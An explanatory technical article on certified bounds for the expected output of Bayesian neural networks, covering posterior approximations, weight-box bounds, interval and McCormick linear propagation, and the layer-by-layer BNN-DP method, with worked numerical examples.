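# Certified Bounds on the Expected Output of Bayesian Neural Networks, and Why They Are Loose

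## What is being bounded, and why can it not be computed exactly?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Its prediction is the average output of all the ordinary networks in this distribution. The spread among those networks gives a measure of the uncertainty that remains after training, which is why BNNs attract interest for uses such as driving, medical imaging and aircraft collision avoidance. As with ordinary networks, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter a BNN's prediction. Certifying a BNN means proving that no change of a stated size does so. The proof depends on the smallest and largest values that the average takes over the permitted inputs. Nobody can compute these values exactly for a network of useful size, so certification methods compute an interval that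 provably contains them.

### A distribution over networks

A feed-forward network passes an input vector x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to every component. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. With two hidden layers the whole computation is

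z₁ = ReLU(W₀x + b₀), z₂ = ReLU(W₁z₁ + b₁), f(x, w) = W₂z₂ + b₂,

where w stands for all the weights and biases together. In regression f(x, w) is the predicted quantity. In classification it is a list of scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum.

Ordinary training searches for one good w. Bayesian training starts from a prior distribution over w and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those w that explain the training data well. The resulting distribution, the posterior, has no usable formula for a neural network, so practitioners approximate it, commonly in one of three ways.

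Gaussian variational inference replaces the posterior with a bell curve for each weight. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) treats the weights as independent and gives each its own mean and standard deviation. It adjusts these by gradient descent to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximation is from the posterior. This only doubles the number of parameters to learn.

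Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior density and records its position from time to time. Each position is a complete set of weights, and in the limit of a long run these sets are true samples from the posterior. HMC requires a lot of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

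Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that this training amounts to fitting an approximate posterior in which random on–off variables multiply the weights. To predict, the user still switches units off at random, runs the network several times and averages the outputs.

A certificate applies to the approximate posterior in use, not the exact posterior defined by Bayes' rule, and the two can differ noticeably. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Izmailov and colleagues found that a variational BNN with independent Gaussian weights picked the same class as their HMC reference on 88.75% of test images, while one HMC chain agreed with the other chains on 94.01%. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats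 these HMC runs as the gold standard. The difference between the posteriors matters little to someone who deploys the Gaussian BNN, because that is the model making the predictions. But the certificate covers the average over all the networks in the Gaussian posterior, of which there are infinitely many, while a running program averages a finite sample, perhaps a hundred, so its output will differ slightly from the certified average. HMC produces a finite list of networks, so the certified average and the deployed one can be the same.

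### From the average to a decision

We write m(x) for the expected output at input x. In regression, m(x) = E[f(x, w)]. In classification, m(x) = E[softmax(f(x, w))], a list with one expected probability per class. The expectation is over w drawn from the posterior, with x held fixed.

The decision made from this average depends on the loss function, which measures how bad each mistake is. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) describes the two standard cases. If the loss is the squared distance from the truth, the best single answer is the mean output. Under the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for any wrong class and 0 for the right one, the best answer is the class with the largest expected softmax probability.

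In classification, the softmax must be applied to each network's logits before averaging, as Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) stress in *Make Sure You're Unsure*. For example, suppose there are two classes and three equally likely networks, whose logits for class 1 exceed those for class 2 by 10, −2 and −2. The average difference is +2, which favours class 1. But the three probabilities of class 1 are about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so the BNN chooses class 2. A method that bounds only the average logits can therefore certify a class that the BNN does not choose.

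### The true range

The guarantee has to hold for a whole set of inputs, T. Usually T is a box around a test point x*: every pixel of an image, say, may move up or down by at most ε. For a single output the two numbers to find are

A = min { m(x) : x in T } and B = max { m(x) : x in T }.

The interval [A, B] is the true range. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) states the certification problem this way, with one interval for each output or class.

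In regression, if the user tolerates a deviation of γ from the prediction m(x*), the BNN is robust exactly when both A and B lie within γ of m(x*). With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so the decision cannot leave class 1 if A for class 1 is above 0.5. For example, Wicker and colleagues studied a BNN that distinguishes speed limits from warning signs. For one photograph of a 50 km/h sign, they proved that the expected probability of "speed limit" stays at or above 0.81 for all images within 2/255 per pixel value, so no image in that box can change the decision. For a nonsense sign, they used upper bounds to certify that the BNN was unsure, since neither class could reach an expected probability of 0.75 anywhere in the box around that image.

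With three or more classes, the decision is fixed if A for the predicted class exceeds B for every other class, but it can also be fixed when this condition fails. Suppose that, as x moves across T, the probability of the predicted class rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while that of a rival rises in step from 0.30 to 0.45. The predicted class always leads, yet its minimum of 0.40 is below the rival's maximum of 0.45. The condition that Berrada and colleagues verify avoids this problem because it bounds the expected difference between the two probabilities at the same x.

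### An integral inside an optimisation

Two difficulties stand in the way of A and B, one nested in the other.

The inner problem is computing the average itself, an integral with one dimension per weight or bias. Even a modest network for MNIST (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels), with one hidden layer of 100 units, has 79,510 weights and biases. Trying just two values of each would mean evaluating 2⁷⁹⁵¹⁰ networks. There is no usable formula either. With Gaussian weights, the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs are Gaussian, but the outputs are not, and the next layer multiplies them by more random weights. Sampling gives a decent estimate of m(x) at one x, but not a proven bound.

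The outer difficulty is the search over T. The function m is not convex, so it can have many local minima, and a downhill search from one starting point may stop at one that is not the lowest. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that checking even one fixed w over all of T is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For fixed weights, there are good solvers based on mixed-integer linear programming, which treats each ReLU as an on–off choice and everything else as linear. These solvers no longer apply when the weights also vary, because the second layer multiplies an unknown weight by an activation that depends on other unknown weights. This produces terms such as w₂w₁x, which are not linear.

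Evaluating the average at many points of T cannot prove a bound over all of T. For MNIST, the box T has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, roughly 10²³⁶, so a test can check only a tiny fraction even of those. Tests that follow the gradient towards damaging inputs are far better at finding failures, but finding none does not prove that none exist. For example, earlier work reported that under a 40-step gradient attack on MNIST, an HMC-trained BNN kept 97.0% accuracy and a variational one 93.8%. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that the code applied softmax twice and that numerical overflow had set many gradients to zero, which left the attack without reliable gradients to follow. After they fixed the code, accuracy fell to 2.19% and 0.07% respectively.

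Testing bounds [A, B] from the inside, since the largest average found in T cannot exceed B and the smallest cannot be below A, apart from sampling error. A certified range encloses [A, B] from the outside. If the tested and certified ranges nearly match, the certified range is tight. If they are far apart, either the attack was weak or the certified range is loose, and the gap alone does not show which.

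### A safe average of unsafe networks

The literature studies a second property, which is easy to confuse with robustness of the decision. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on all of T. In symbols, with S the set of acceptable outputs,

P_safe = Prob over w ( f(x, w) is in S for every x in T ).

Here we check each network over all inputs first, then compute the probability. For the decision, we average the networks' outputs first, then check the average over all inputs. The order can change the answer entirely. For example, the table covers three equally likely networks and two classes, with T divided into thirds. It gives each network's lowest probability of the correct class in each third.

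| | Left third | Middle third | Right third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Network 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Network 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average, at least | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Every network misclassifies some input in T, so P_safe is zero. But the average probability of the correct class is at least 0.73 on all of T, so the decision is robust. The networks fail on different inputs, and averaging compensates for these failures, which is much of its appeal. P_safe can also be high when the decision is wrong. If two networks give the correct class probability 0.55 at every input and the third gives it 0.05, then P_safe is two thirds, but the average is 0.38 and the decision is wrong at every input.

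P_safe also needs a threshold before anyone can act on it. In a study of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, Wicker and colleagues counted a set of inputs as safe when P_safe was above 0.98 and as unsafe when it was below 0.05. Robustness of the decision either holds or does not, and it is the relevant property for anyone who acts on the averaged prediction. Readers may need to check which of the two properties a paper means. For example, Batten and colleagues say the method in *Make Sure You're Unsure* bounds probabilistic robustness, although that method's condition for robust classification is on the expected softmax.

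### Sound bounds and statistical certificates

An interval [L, U], called the certified range, is sound if L ≤ A and B ≤ U always hold, with no probability of error. A sound method need not be complete. The certified range can be too wide to prove robustness even when the BNN is robust, so a BNN that is not certified is not necessarily unsafe.

Statistical certificates allow a small chance of being wrong. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew networks from the posterior, ran a formal verifier on each over the whole of T, and used the proportion that passed as an estimate of probabilistic robustness. To be within θ of the true probability, except with probability δ, a standard inequality due to Chernoff asks for

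n > ln(2/δ) / (2θ²)

networks. For θ = δ = 0.05 that is 738 networks, each with its own expensive verification, though their procedure can stop sooner when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Only the weights are sampled here, and every input in T still counts. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) samples inputs as well, so its confidence level covers both.

### Interval and affine relaxation

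Sound methods avoid the intractable problem by relaxation, which replaces a difficult function with simpler ones that lie below and above it. Adams and colleagues define the two kinds in general use. An interval relaxation of a function g over a set is a pair of constants that bound g from below and above everywhere on the set. An affine relaxation uses two straight lines (planes, in higher dimensions) instead of constants.

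The difference is easy to see for a ReLU whose input u can lie anywhere from −1 to 2. Its graph is zero up to u = 0 and then rises to 2. The interval relaxation is the rectangle around this graph, from 0 to 2. The affine relaxation uses the straight line joining the ends of the graph, (2/3)(u + 1), as the upper bound and the line u as the lower bound. The region between these bounds is a triangle with a quarter of the rectangle's area.

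The area matters less than the lines' dependence on u. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(u) − u, whose values range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of ReLU(u), [0, 2], and u, [−1, 2], so it returns [−2, 3], which is five times as wide as the true range. The lower end, −2, would require ReLU(u) to be 0 while u is 2, which is impossible. With the lines, the lower bound is u − u = 0, and the upper bound is (2/3)(u + 1) − u, which reaches its maximum of 1 at u = −1, so the resulting range is exact. Affine relaxation is not always exact, and it takes more computation than interval arithmetic.

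Once a method has found two affine functions of x that enclose the expected output m(x) throughout T, the search over inputs is trivial, because an affine function reaches its minimum and maximum over a box at corners determined by the signs of its coefficients. Finding these two functions is the hard part, because the relaxation must also handle the average over the weights. To do this, some methods divide the weight space into boxes, some average one layer at a time, and some use Lagrangian duality. In every case, relaxation can only lower L and raise U. The relaxation loss is the width this adds beyond the actual variation of m over T.

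## How do boxes of weights bound the expected output?

The weight-box method groups networks with similar weights into boxes. For each box, it finds the lowest and highest output that any network in the box can produce on any input in T. It then averages these extremes across the boxes, weighting each box by its posterior probability. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, first used such boxes to bound P_safe, the probability that a random network is safe on all of T, by adding up the probabilities of boxes in which every network is safe. Wicker and colleagues later adapted the boxes to the expected output, where each box contributes its two extremes to the average whether or not it is safe.

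### The bound and its proof

Let g(x, w) be the quantity to average, so that m(x) = E[g(x, w)]. In regression it is the network's output, and in classification it is the softmax probability of one class. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and put a box around it by letting each weight move up or down by a fixed margin, usually a few standard deviations. Repeat this to get boxes J₁, …, Jₙ that do not overlap.
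2. For each box Jᵢ, compute numbers lᵢ and uᵢ such that lᵢ ≤ g(x, w) ≤ uᵢ for every w in the box and every x in T.
3. Compute the posterior probability P(Jᵢ) of each box. Whatever is left, p₀ = 1 − Σ P(Jᵢ), is the uncovered mass, the probability of the weights that lie in no box.
4. Assume the worst about the uncovered mass. If g always lies between g⁻ and g⁺, the certified range is [L, U], with

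L = Σ P(Jᵢ) lᵢ + p₀ g⁻ and U = Σ P(Jᵢ) uᵢ + p₀ g⁺.

For a softmax probability, g⁻ = 0 and g⁺ = 1. The bound on the expected output is Proposition 2 of Wicker and colleagues, who state it with the exact minimum and maximum over each box. The exact values are usually infeasible to compute, but any valid lᵢ and uᵢ also work.

The proof is short. Fix an input x in T and split the average into the part from each box and the part from the remaining weights:

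m(x) = Σ ∫_{Jᵢ} g(x, w) p(w) dw + ∫_{rest} g(x, w) p(w) dw,

where p(w) is the posterior density. Inside Jᵢ, g is at least lᵢ, so that integral is at least lᵢ P(Jᵢ). Everywhere else g is at least g⁻, so the last integral is at least p₀ g⁻. Adding these up gives m(x) ≥ L. Since L does not depend on x, it lies below m at every point of T, and therefore below the minimum A. The same argument with the signs reversed gives U ≥ B.

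For example, suppose two boxes have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. For every network and input, the probability of the correct class lies between 0.90 and 0.98 in the first box and between 0.70 and 0.90 in the second. Then L = 0.45 + 0.21 + 0 = 0.66 and U = 0.49 + 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.96. The uncovered mass accounts for 0.20 of the 0.30 difference between U and L.

In classification, posterior probability outside the boxes always adds its full amount to the width of the interval between the bounds. If the boxes cover a total probability p, the lower bound for the predicted class is at most p, and the upper bound for any other class is at least 1 − p. Comparing these two bounds can therefore certify a decision only if the boxes cover more than half of the posterior.

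The result is sound even though step 1 uses random sampling, because the proof works for any boxes that do not overlap. An unlucky draw can only make the range wider. Sampling is a convenient way to put boxes where the posterior has most of its probability. A larger margin makes each box cover more of the posterior, but the box then contains more varied networks, which pushes lᵢ and uᵢ apart.

For P_safe, Batten and colleagues place the boxes better by expanding safe boxes step by step, guided by the network's gradient, which gave bounds up to 40% tighter. Their search needs a test for whether a box is safe. There is no such test for the expected output, because every box counts towards the average.

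### Intervals for weights and activations

Step 2 requires bounds that hold jointly over the weight box and T. For fixed weights, interval bound propagation starts from each input's interval and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. With a weight box, each weight also has an interval.

Before its activation function, a unit computes the sum of products w z plus a bias, where z is an activation from the previous layer. Suppose w lies in [w⁻, w⁺] and z in [z⁻, z⁺]. If we hold z fixed, the product is a straight line in w, so its smallest and largest values occur at the ends of the interval for w. The same is true of z when we hold w fixed. The extremes of the product must therefore be among the four corner values

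w⁻z⁻, w⁻z⁺, w⁺z⁻ and w⁺z⁺.

For instance, if w is in [−1, 2] and z is in [1, 3], the products at the corners are −1, −3, 2 and 6, so wz lies in [−3, 6]. Adding the lower ends of the product and bias intervals gives a lower bound on the sum, and adding the upper ends gives an upper bound. ReLU and most other activation functions never decrease, so applying the function to these two bounds gives the interval for the next layer.

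In a classifier, the last layer produces an interval for each logit. The softmax probability of a class rises with its own logit and falls as the others rise. We therefore get the lower bound from the lowest logit of that class and the highest logits of the others, and the upper bound from its highest logit and the lowest logits of the others. If the logit of class 1 lies in [2, 4] and that of class 2 in [−1, 1], the probability of class 1 is at least e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and at most e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.99.

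The four corners give the exact range of a single product. Wicker and colleagues also mention a faster scheme, which is still sound, and cite an over-approximation factor of 1.5. This factor arises when a program stores each interval as a midpoint and a radius, which lets it use ordinary matrix multiplication. For example, [0, 2] times [0, 2] is [0, 4], but the midpoint–radius rule gives [−2, 4], which is 1.5 times as wide.

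Interval propagation can give much looser bounds when two units depend on the same input, as interval arithmetic did earlier for ReLU(u) − u. Suppose two units compute h₁ = w₁x and h₂ = w₂x, with both weights in [0.9, 1.1] and x in [1, 2]. Each unit has the interval [0.9, 2.2]. If the next layer computes h₁ − h₂, interval arithmetic returns [−1.3, 1.3]. But h₁ − h₂ equals (w₁ − w₂)x, which always lies in [−0.4, 0.4].

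### Linear bounds for a product of two unknowns

Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence by bounding each unit above and below with affine functions of the input and the weights. When the weights are fixed, only the activation functions are non-linear, and straight lines like those drawn earlier around the ReLU bound them. With uncertain weights, the product w z is also non-linear and needs its own bounds.

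McCormick's inequalities, a standard tool in non-convex optimisation, provide them. Inside the box, w − w⁻ and z − z⁻ are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out (w − w⁻)(z − z⁻) ≥ 0 gives

w z ≥ w⁻z + z⁻w − w⁻z⁻.

The right-hand side is affine in w and z. Likewise, (w⁺ − w)(z − z⁻) ≥ 0 gives the upper bound

w z ≤ w⁺z + z⁻w − w⁺z⁻.

Applied to the two units above, these inequalities give h₁ ≤ 1.1x + w₁ − 1.1 and h₂ ≥ 0.9x + w₂ − 0.9. Subtracting, we get

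h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.2x + w₁ − w₂ − 0.2,

whose maximum over the box is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. The lower bound is −0.4 by the same steps, so here the linear method finds the exact range, while interval propagation returned one more than three times as wide.

In a deeper network, the procedure alternates between McCormick's inequalities, which bound the products in a layer, and pairs of straight lines, which bound each activation function. Substituting each set of bounds into the next gives lower and upper bounds that are affine functions of x and of all the weights up to that layer. When a coefficient is negative, the lower bound of one layer uses the upper bound of the layer before. At the output (before the softmax, in a classifier), lᵢ is the minimum of the lower bound over T and the weight box, and uᵢ is the maximum of the upper bound over the same set. Wicker and colleagues found in 2020 that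 linear propagation tended to give tighter bounds than interval propagation.

### The probability of a box

Under an independent Gaussian posterior, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. If weight j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ, and the box allows it to range from wⱼ⁻ to wⱼ⁺, then

P(J) = ∏ⱼ [ Φ((wⱼ⁺ − μⱼ)/sⱼ) − Φ((wⱼ⁻ − μⱼ)/sⱼ) ],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. This is why the method uses boxes and not balls or other shapes: the integral over the weights becomes a product of numbers that any statistics library can compute. A margin of 3 standard deviations around the mean gives a factor of 0.9973 for each weight, and the product shrinks as the network grows. A box centred on a sample covers less than one of the same size centred on the mean. If the sampled weight is one standard deviation above its mean, for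 instance, its factor drops to 0.977. If the posterior has correlations between weights, the product formula no longer applies, and the probability of the box requires numerical integration.

The formula for L and U also requires that boxes do not overlap. If the same box appeared twice, with probability 0.6 and lower bound 0.9, the sum would be 1.08, which is impossible for a probability. Sampled boxes can easily overlap, and the parts left after cutting one box out of another are generally not boxes. But the overlap of two boxes is always a box, so its probability is easy to compute. On the overlap both lower bounds hold, so we can use the larger one. Two overlapping boxes therefore contribute at least

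P(J₁) l₁ + P(J₂) l₂ − P(J₁ ∩ J₂) min(l₁, l₂).

For more boxes, Wicker and colleagues use Bonferroni inequalities, which correct for overlaps between pairs of boxes, then triples, and so on. The bound is still valid if the corrections stop at a suitable point. For example, the sum of the box probabilities minus the probabilities of all pairwise overlaps never exceeds the total probability covered.

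This step is much simpler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which represents the posterior as a finite list of networks. The margin can be zero, so each box shrinks to a point, with probability 1/N if there are N equally weighted networks. Because the weights are fixed within each box, McCormick's inequalities are unnecessary, and any verifier for ordinary networks can supply lᵢ and uᵢ. If we include every network on the list, the boxes cover all the probability mass.

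This method requires one verification per network, and skipping networks quickly weakens the result. Verifying 100 networks out of 500 leaves 0.8 of the mass uncovered, too much to certify any decision. In a small network, a single wide box around a sample from a Gaussian posterior can cover far more than 0.2. Treating the list of networks itself as the posterior avoids the chance of error that Monte Carlo sampling would introduce, which Wicker and colleagues suggested in 2020 for estimating the probabilities of boxes under HMC.

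### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden layer shows how all this fits together. Let the output be

f(x, w) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), with x in [1, 2],

where w₁ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and w₂ independently has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Because x is positive, ReLU(w₁x) = x · ReLU(w₁). The average of ReLU(w₁) is about 1.083, a little above 1 because ReLU removes the negative values. The average of w₂ is 1, so the expected output is m(x) ≈ 1.083x. The true range is therefore about [1.08, 2.17].

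A single box centred on the mean, with a margin of 3 standard deviations, covers w₁ in [−2, 4] and w₂ in [−0.5, 2.5]. The corner values of w₁x are −2, −4, 4 and 8, so w₁x lies in [−4, 8] and its ReLU in [0, 8]. Multiplying by w₂ gives corner values of 0, −4, 0 and 20, so the output lies in [−4, 20]. This interval has width 24, compared with a true width of about 1.08.

None of this excess comes from interval propagation. The network with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2.5 really does output 20 at x = 2, and the one with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = −0.5 really does output −4. The range is wide because the method treats every network in the box as if it were the most extreme one, although such networks are very rare. Other margins show the trade-off between coverage and width:

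| Margin (standard deviations) | Probability of the box | Output over the box and T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.466 | [0, 6] |
| 2 | 0.911 | [0, 12] |
| 3 | 0.9946 | [−4, 20] |
| 4 | 0.9999 | [−10, 30] |

Even the smallest of these boxes gives an interval more than five times as wide as the true range, and that box leaves out more than half of the posterior.

Linear propagation gives the same interval for the 3-standard-deviation box, but it reaches it by a different route. Write z for ReLU(w₁x), which lies in [0, 8]. McCormick's upper bound for w₂z is 2.5z. The line above the ReLU on [−4, 8] is (2/3)(w₁x + 4), and w₁x is at most 4x + w₁ − 4. Putting these together gives

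f(x, w) ≤ (5/3)(4x + w₁).

The maximum is 20, at x = 2 and w₁ = 4. This sets w₁ to its largest value in the box, but we only need to bound the average. The average of w₁ within the box is 1, because the box is symmetric around the mean. Averaging the affine bound over w₁ instead of maximising it gives (5/3)(8 + 1) = 15 at x = 2. The same change raises the lower bound from −4 to −3. Proposition 2 does not allow these tighter bounds, because it uses only the two extremes of each box.

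Using more boxes can tighten the bounds. Cutting the box at the mean of each weight produces four boxes with probability 0.2487 each. Their output intervals are [−1, 2], [0, 5], [−4, 8] and [1, 20]. The weighted sum is about [−0.99, 8.70], so the width falls from 24 to 9.7. Cutting each weight's interval into six pieces, each one standard deviation wide, gives 36 boxes and a sum of about [0.48, 3.78]. In this example, ever finer boxes covering the whole posterior would bring the range to within 0.01 of the true one at each end. A larger gap can remain in other networks, because each box may take its extreme at a different input. The number of boxes is also a problem, since six pieces per weight give 6ⁿ boxes for n weights.

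### Regression and the uncovered mass

The sums in this example omit the weights outside the box. The box with a margin of 3 standard deviations has probability 0.9946, and the formula still requires a worst-case value for the other 0.0054. In classification that value is 0 or 1, so the uncovered mass would widen the range by only 0.0054. In regression the output has no natural limits. Gaussian weights can be arbitrarily large, so g⁻ is −∞ and g⁺ is +∞, and the formula returns an infinite range if any mass is uncovered. Finitely many bounded boxes always leave some of a Gaussian posterior uncovered, so [−4, 20] is a certified range only for a modified BNN whose weights cannot leave the box.

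Wicker and colleagues say that the bound for regression follows by using the identity function in place of the softmax. Their appendices give an algorithm that replaces the softmax extremes of each box with the output extremes, then adds the uncovered mass times the lowest possible output, but they give no finite value for that output. An appendix on other loss functions does give finite bounds for the median, which is the best prediction when the loss is the absolute error. The median stays bounded as long as the uncovered mass is below one half. Here the box holds 99.46% of the networks, so the median output must lie in [−4, 20] whatever the other networks output. The mean, however, can shift by any amount even when the uncovered mass is tiny. For example, one network in a million with an output of a billion would shift it by 1,000.

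The regression experiments in the 2023 preprint, on concrete strength and power plant output, certify P_safe. Uncovered mass is harmless there because a probability lies between 0 and 1. However, a bound on P_safe is hard to convert into a bound on the mean. Wicker and colleagues state in the 2020 paper that if "safe" means an output above a positive number a, the expected output is at least a times P_safe throughout T. This holds for outputs that are never negative, such as probabilities, but it can fail in regression. If 99% of networks output 2 everywhere and 1% output −1,000, then P_safe for a = 1 is 0.99, while the expected output is about −8.

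A finite bound is possible if we use the fact that very large weights are also very improbable. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights outside the boxes contribute at most

√( E[f(x, w)²] · p₀ )

to the expected output, in either direction. In the two-weight network, E[f(x, w)²] is about 2.41x², which is at most 9.62 on T. With p₀ = 0.0054, the correction is about 0.23. Adding it to the sum over 36 boxes gives a sound range of about [0.25, 4.01] for the original Gaussian BNN. This takes an extra ingredient that Proposition 2 does not include, an upper bound on the average squared output. For two weights it is a one-line calculation, but in a deep network it too would have to come from a bound carried through the layers.

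## How does averaging one layer at a time bound it?

The weight-box method takes the extremes of each box first and averages afterwards, which gave the two-weight network a range of [−4, 20] instead of [1.08, 2.17]. BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, averages first. It starts at the last layer and averages over that layer's weights, holding the incoming activations fixed, then repeats this one layer back at a time until it reaches the input. It uses relaxation only where the resulting function is too complicated to carry further back.

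DP stands for dynamic programming, a technique that solves a problem with several stages by working backwards from the last one. Here the stages are the layers, the state is the activations, and each layer's random weights map the current state to the next.

### Value functions

Take the network with two hidden layers from the beginning, and let h be the identity in regression or the softmax in classification. The value function Vₖ(z) is the expected final output when the activations at layer k equal z, averaged over the weights of all later layers. Starting from the output, the definitions are

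V₂(z) = E[ h(W₂z + b₂) ],

V₁(z) = E[ V₂(ReLU(W₁z + b₁)) ],

V₀(x) = E[ V₁(ReLU(W₀x + b₀)) ].

Each expectation is over the weights and biases of only one layer. The central theorem of BNN-DP is that V₀(x) = m(x), so the last function in this chain is the expected output.

The proof uses the law of total expectation, which lets us average first with some of the random variables held fixed, then over those variables. With the weights of the first two layers held fixed, z₂ is a fixed vector, and averaging h(W₂z₂ + b₂) over the last layer's weights gives V₂(z₂) by definition. Hence m(x) = E[V₂(z₂)]. With only the first layer's weights held fixed, z₁ is fixed, and averaging V₂(z₂) over W₁ and b₁ gives V₁(z₁). Hence m(x) = E[V₁(z₁)], which is V₀(x). A deeper network needs more rounds of the same step.

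The argument relies on the weights of different layers being independent. Otherwise, fixing the early weights would change the distribution of the later ones, and the inner average would no longer be V₂. For example, the network w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) might have weights that are both 1 or both −1, with probability one half each. At x = 1, the output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the expected output is 0.5. Averaging w₂ on its own gives 0, so the recursion returns V₀ = 0.

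Gaussian variational inference with independent weights meets the condition. Adams and colleagues also allow correlations among the weights that enter the same unit. For correlations between layers, they suggest averaging the value functions over a partition of the correlated weights. This would reintroduce regions of weight space and some of the computation they require.

### How a bound moves back through the layers

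The theorem does not make m(x) computable by itself. V₁ is generally not convex and has no usable formula either, but bounds on it are enough. Suppose V₂⁻ and V₂⁺ are simpler functions with V₂⁻(z) ≤ V₂(z) ≤ V₂⁺(z) for every z. Averaging preserves inequalities, so

E[ V₂⁻(ReLU(W₁z + b₁)) ] ≤ V₁(z) ≤ E[ V₂⁺(ReLU(W₁z + b₁)) ].

If these two averages are still too complicated, we replace the lower one with a simpler function below it and the upper one with a simpler function above it, then go back another layer. When we reach the input, we have two functions that enclose m. L is the minimum of the lower function over T, and U is the maximum of the upper function over T.

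Averaging cannot enlarge an error, so if V₂⁺ is never more than δ above V₂, the average of V₂⁺ is never more than δ above V₁. At worst, then, the errors from different layers add up. However, the bounds must hold for every activation vector that the random weights can produce, and Gaussian weights can produce arbitrarily large ones. A single pair of planes rarely stays close to a curved function over an unbounded region, so deeper networks need a partition of the activations.

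In regression, the last layer needs no relaxation because h is the identity, so V₂(z) = E[W₂]z + E[b₂] is already affine in z. The variances of the output weights affect how much the networks' outputs vary, but the average depends only on the weights' posterior means.

### One hidden layer

Regression with one hidden layer therefore has a single non-linear step to bound. Write uᵢ for the pre-activation of unit i, the number that enters its ReLU, and cᵢ for the mean of its output weight. Then

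m(x) = c₀ + Σ cᵢ E[ReLU(uᵢ)],

where c₀ is the mean of the output bias. For a fixed input x, each pre-activation is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by constants, plus a Gaussian bias, so it is Gaussian too. If the weights are independent, its mean and variance are

μ(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ E[wⱼ] + E[b] and σ²(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ² Var[wⱼ] + Var[b].

The mean is affine in the input and the variance is quadratic.

What remains is the average of ReLU(u) for a Gaussian u, known as the mean of a rectified Gaussian. Write u = μ + σt, with t a standard Gaussian variable whose density is φ(t). The ReLU lets u through when t is above −μ/σ, so the average is the integral of (μ + σt)φ(t) from −μ/σ to infinity. The first term contributes μ times the probability that t exceeds −μ/σ, which is Φ(μ/σ). For the second term, the derivative of −φ(t) is tφ(t), so the integral is σφ(μ/σ). Together,

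g(μ, σ) = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ).

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, trace this formula's use in neural networks to work by Frey and Hinton in 1999. With μ = σ = 1, the formula gives 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083, the average of ReLU(w₁) in the two-weight network.

With one hidden layer, the expected output at any single input can be computed exactly with one evaluation of g per unit. The relaxation is needed only for the search over T. The range is finite, and it is sound for the whole posterior because the calculation doesn't cut off the Gaussian tails.

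### The tangent below

The lower bound relies on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents.

Adams and colleagues prove that g is convex from its derivatives. The slope in μ is Φ(μ/σ) and the slope in σ is φ(μ/σ). Differentiating again gives the matrix of second derivatives,

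(φ(μ/σ)/σ) · c cᵀ, with c = (1, −μ/σ).

For any direction v, vᵀc cᵀv = (c·v)², which is never negative, so g does not curve downwards in any direction. (Their proof prints c as (1, 1/σ), which does not reproduce the second derivatives listed just above it. The conclusion is correct.)

The bound requires the average of ReLU(w·x + b) over the weights to be convex in x. A shorter proof of this is that ReLU(w·x + b) is convex in x for any fixed weights, and an average of convex functions is convex. This holds for every distribution of the weights, not just Gaussians.

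We can therefore pick any point x* in T and use the tangent there as the lower bound. Its gradient is

Φ(μ/σ) ∇μ + φ(μ/σ) ∇σ,

evaluated at x*. A poor choice of x* makes the bound looser, but never unsound.

In one dimension, the chord gives the upper bound. This straight line between the two ends of the graph lies above a convex function everywhere in between. Suppose a unit's pre-activation has mean x and standard deviation 1, with x in [−1, 1], for example because the incoming weight is exactly 1 and the bias is a standard Gaussian. The tangent at 0 is then 0.399 + 0.5x, and the chord is 0.583 + 0.5x.

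| x | Tangent at 0 | Mean activation | Chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.101 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| −0.5 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.583 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.698 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.899 | 1.083 | 1.083 |

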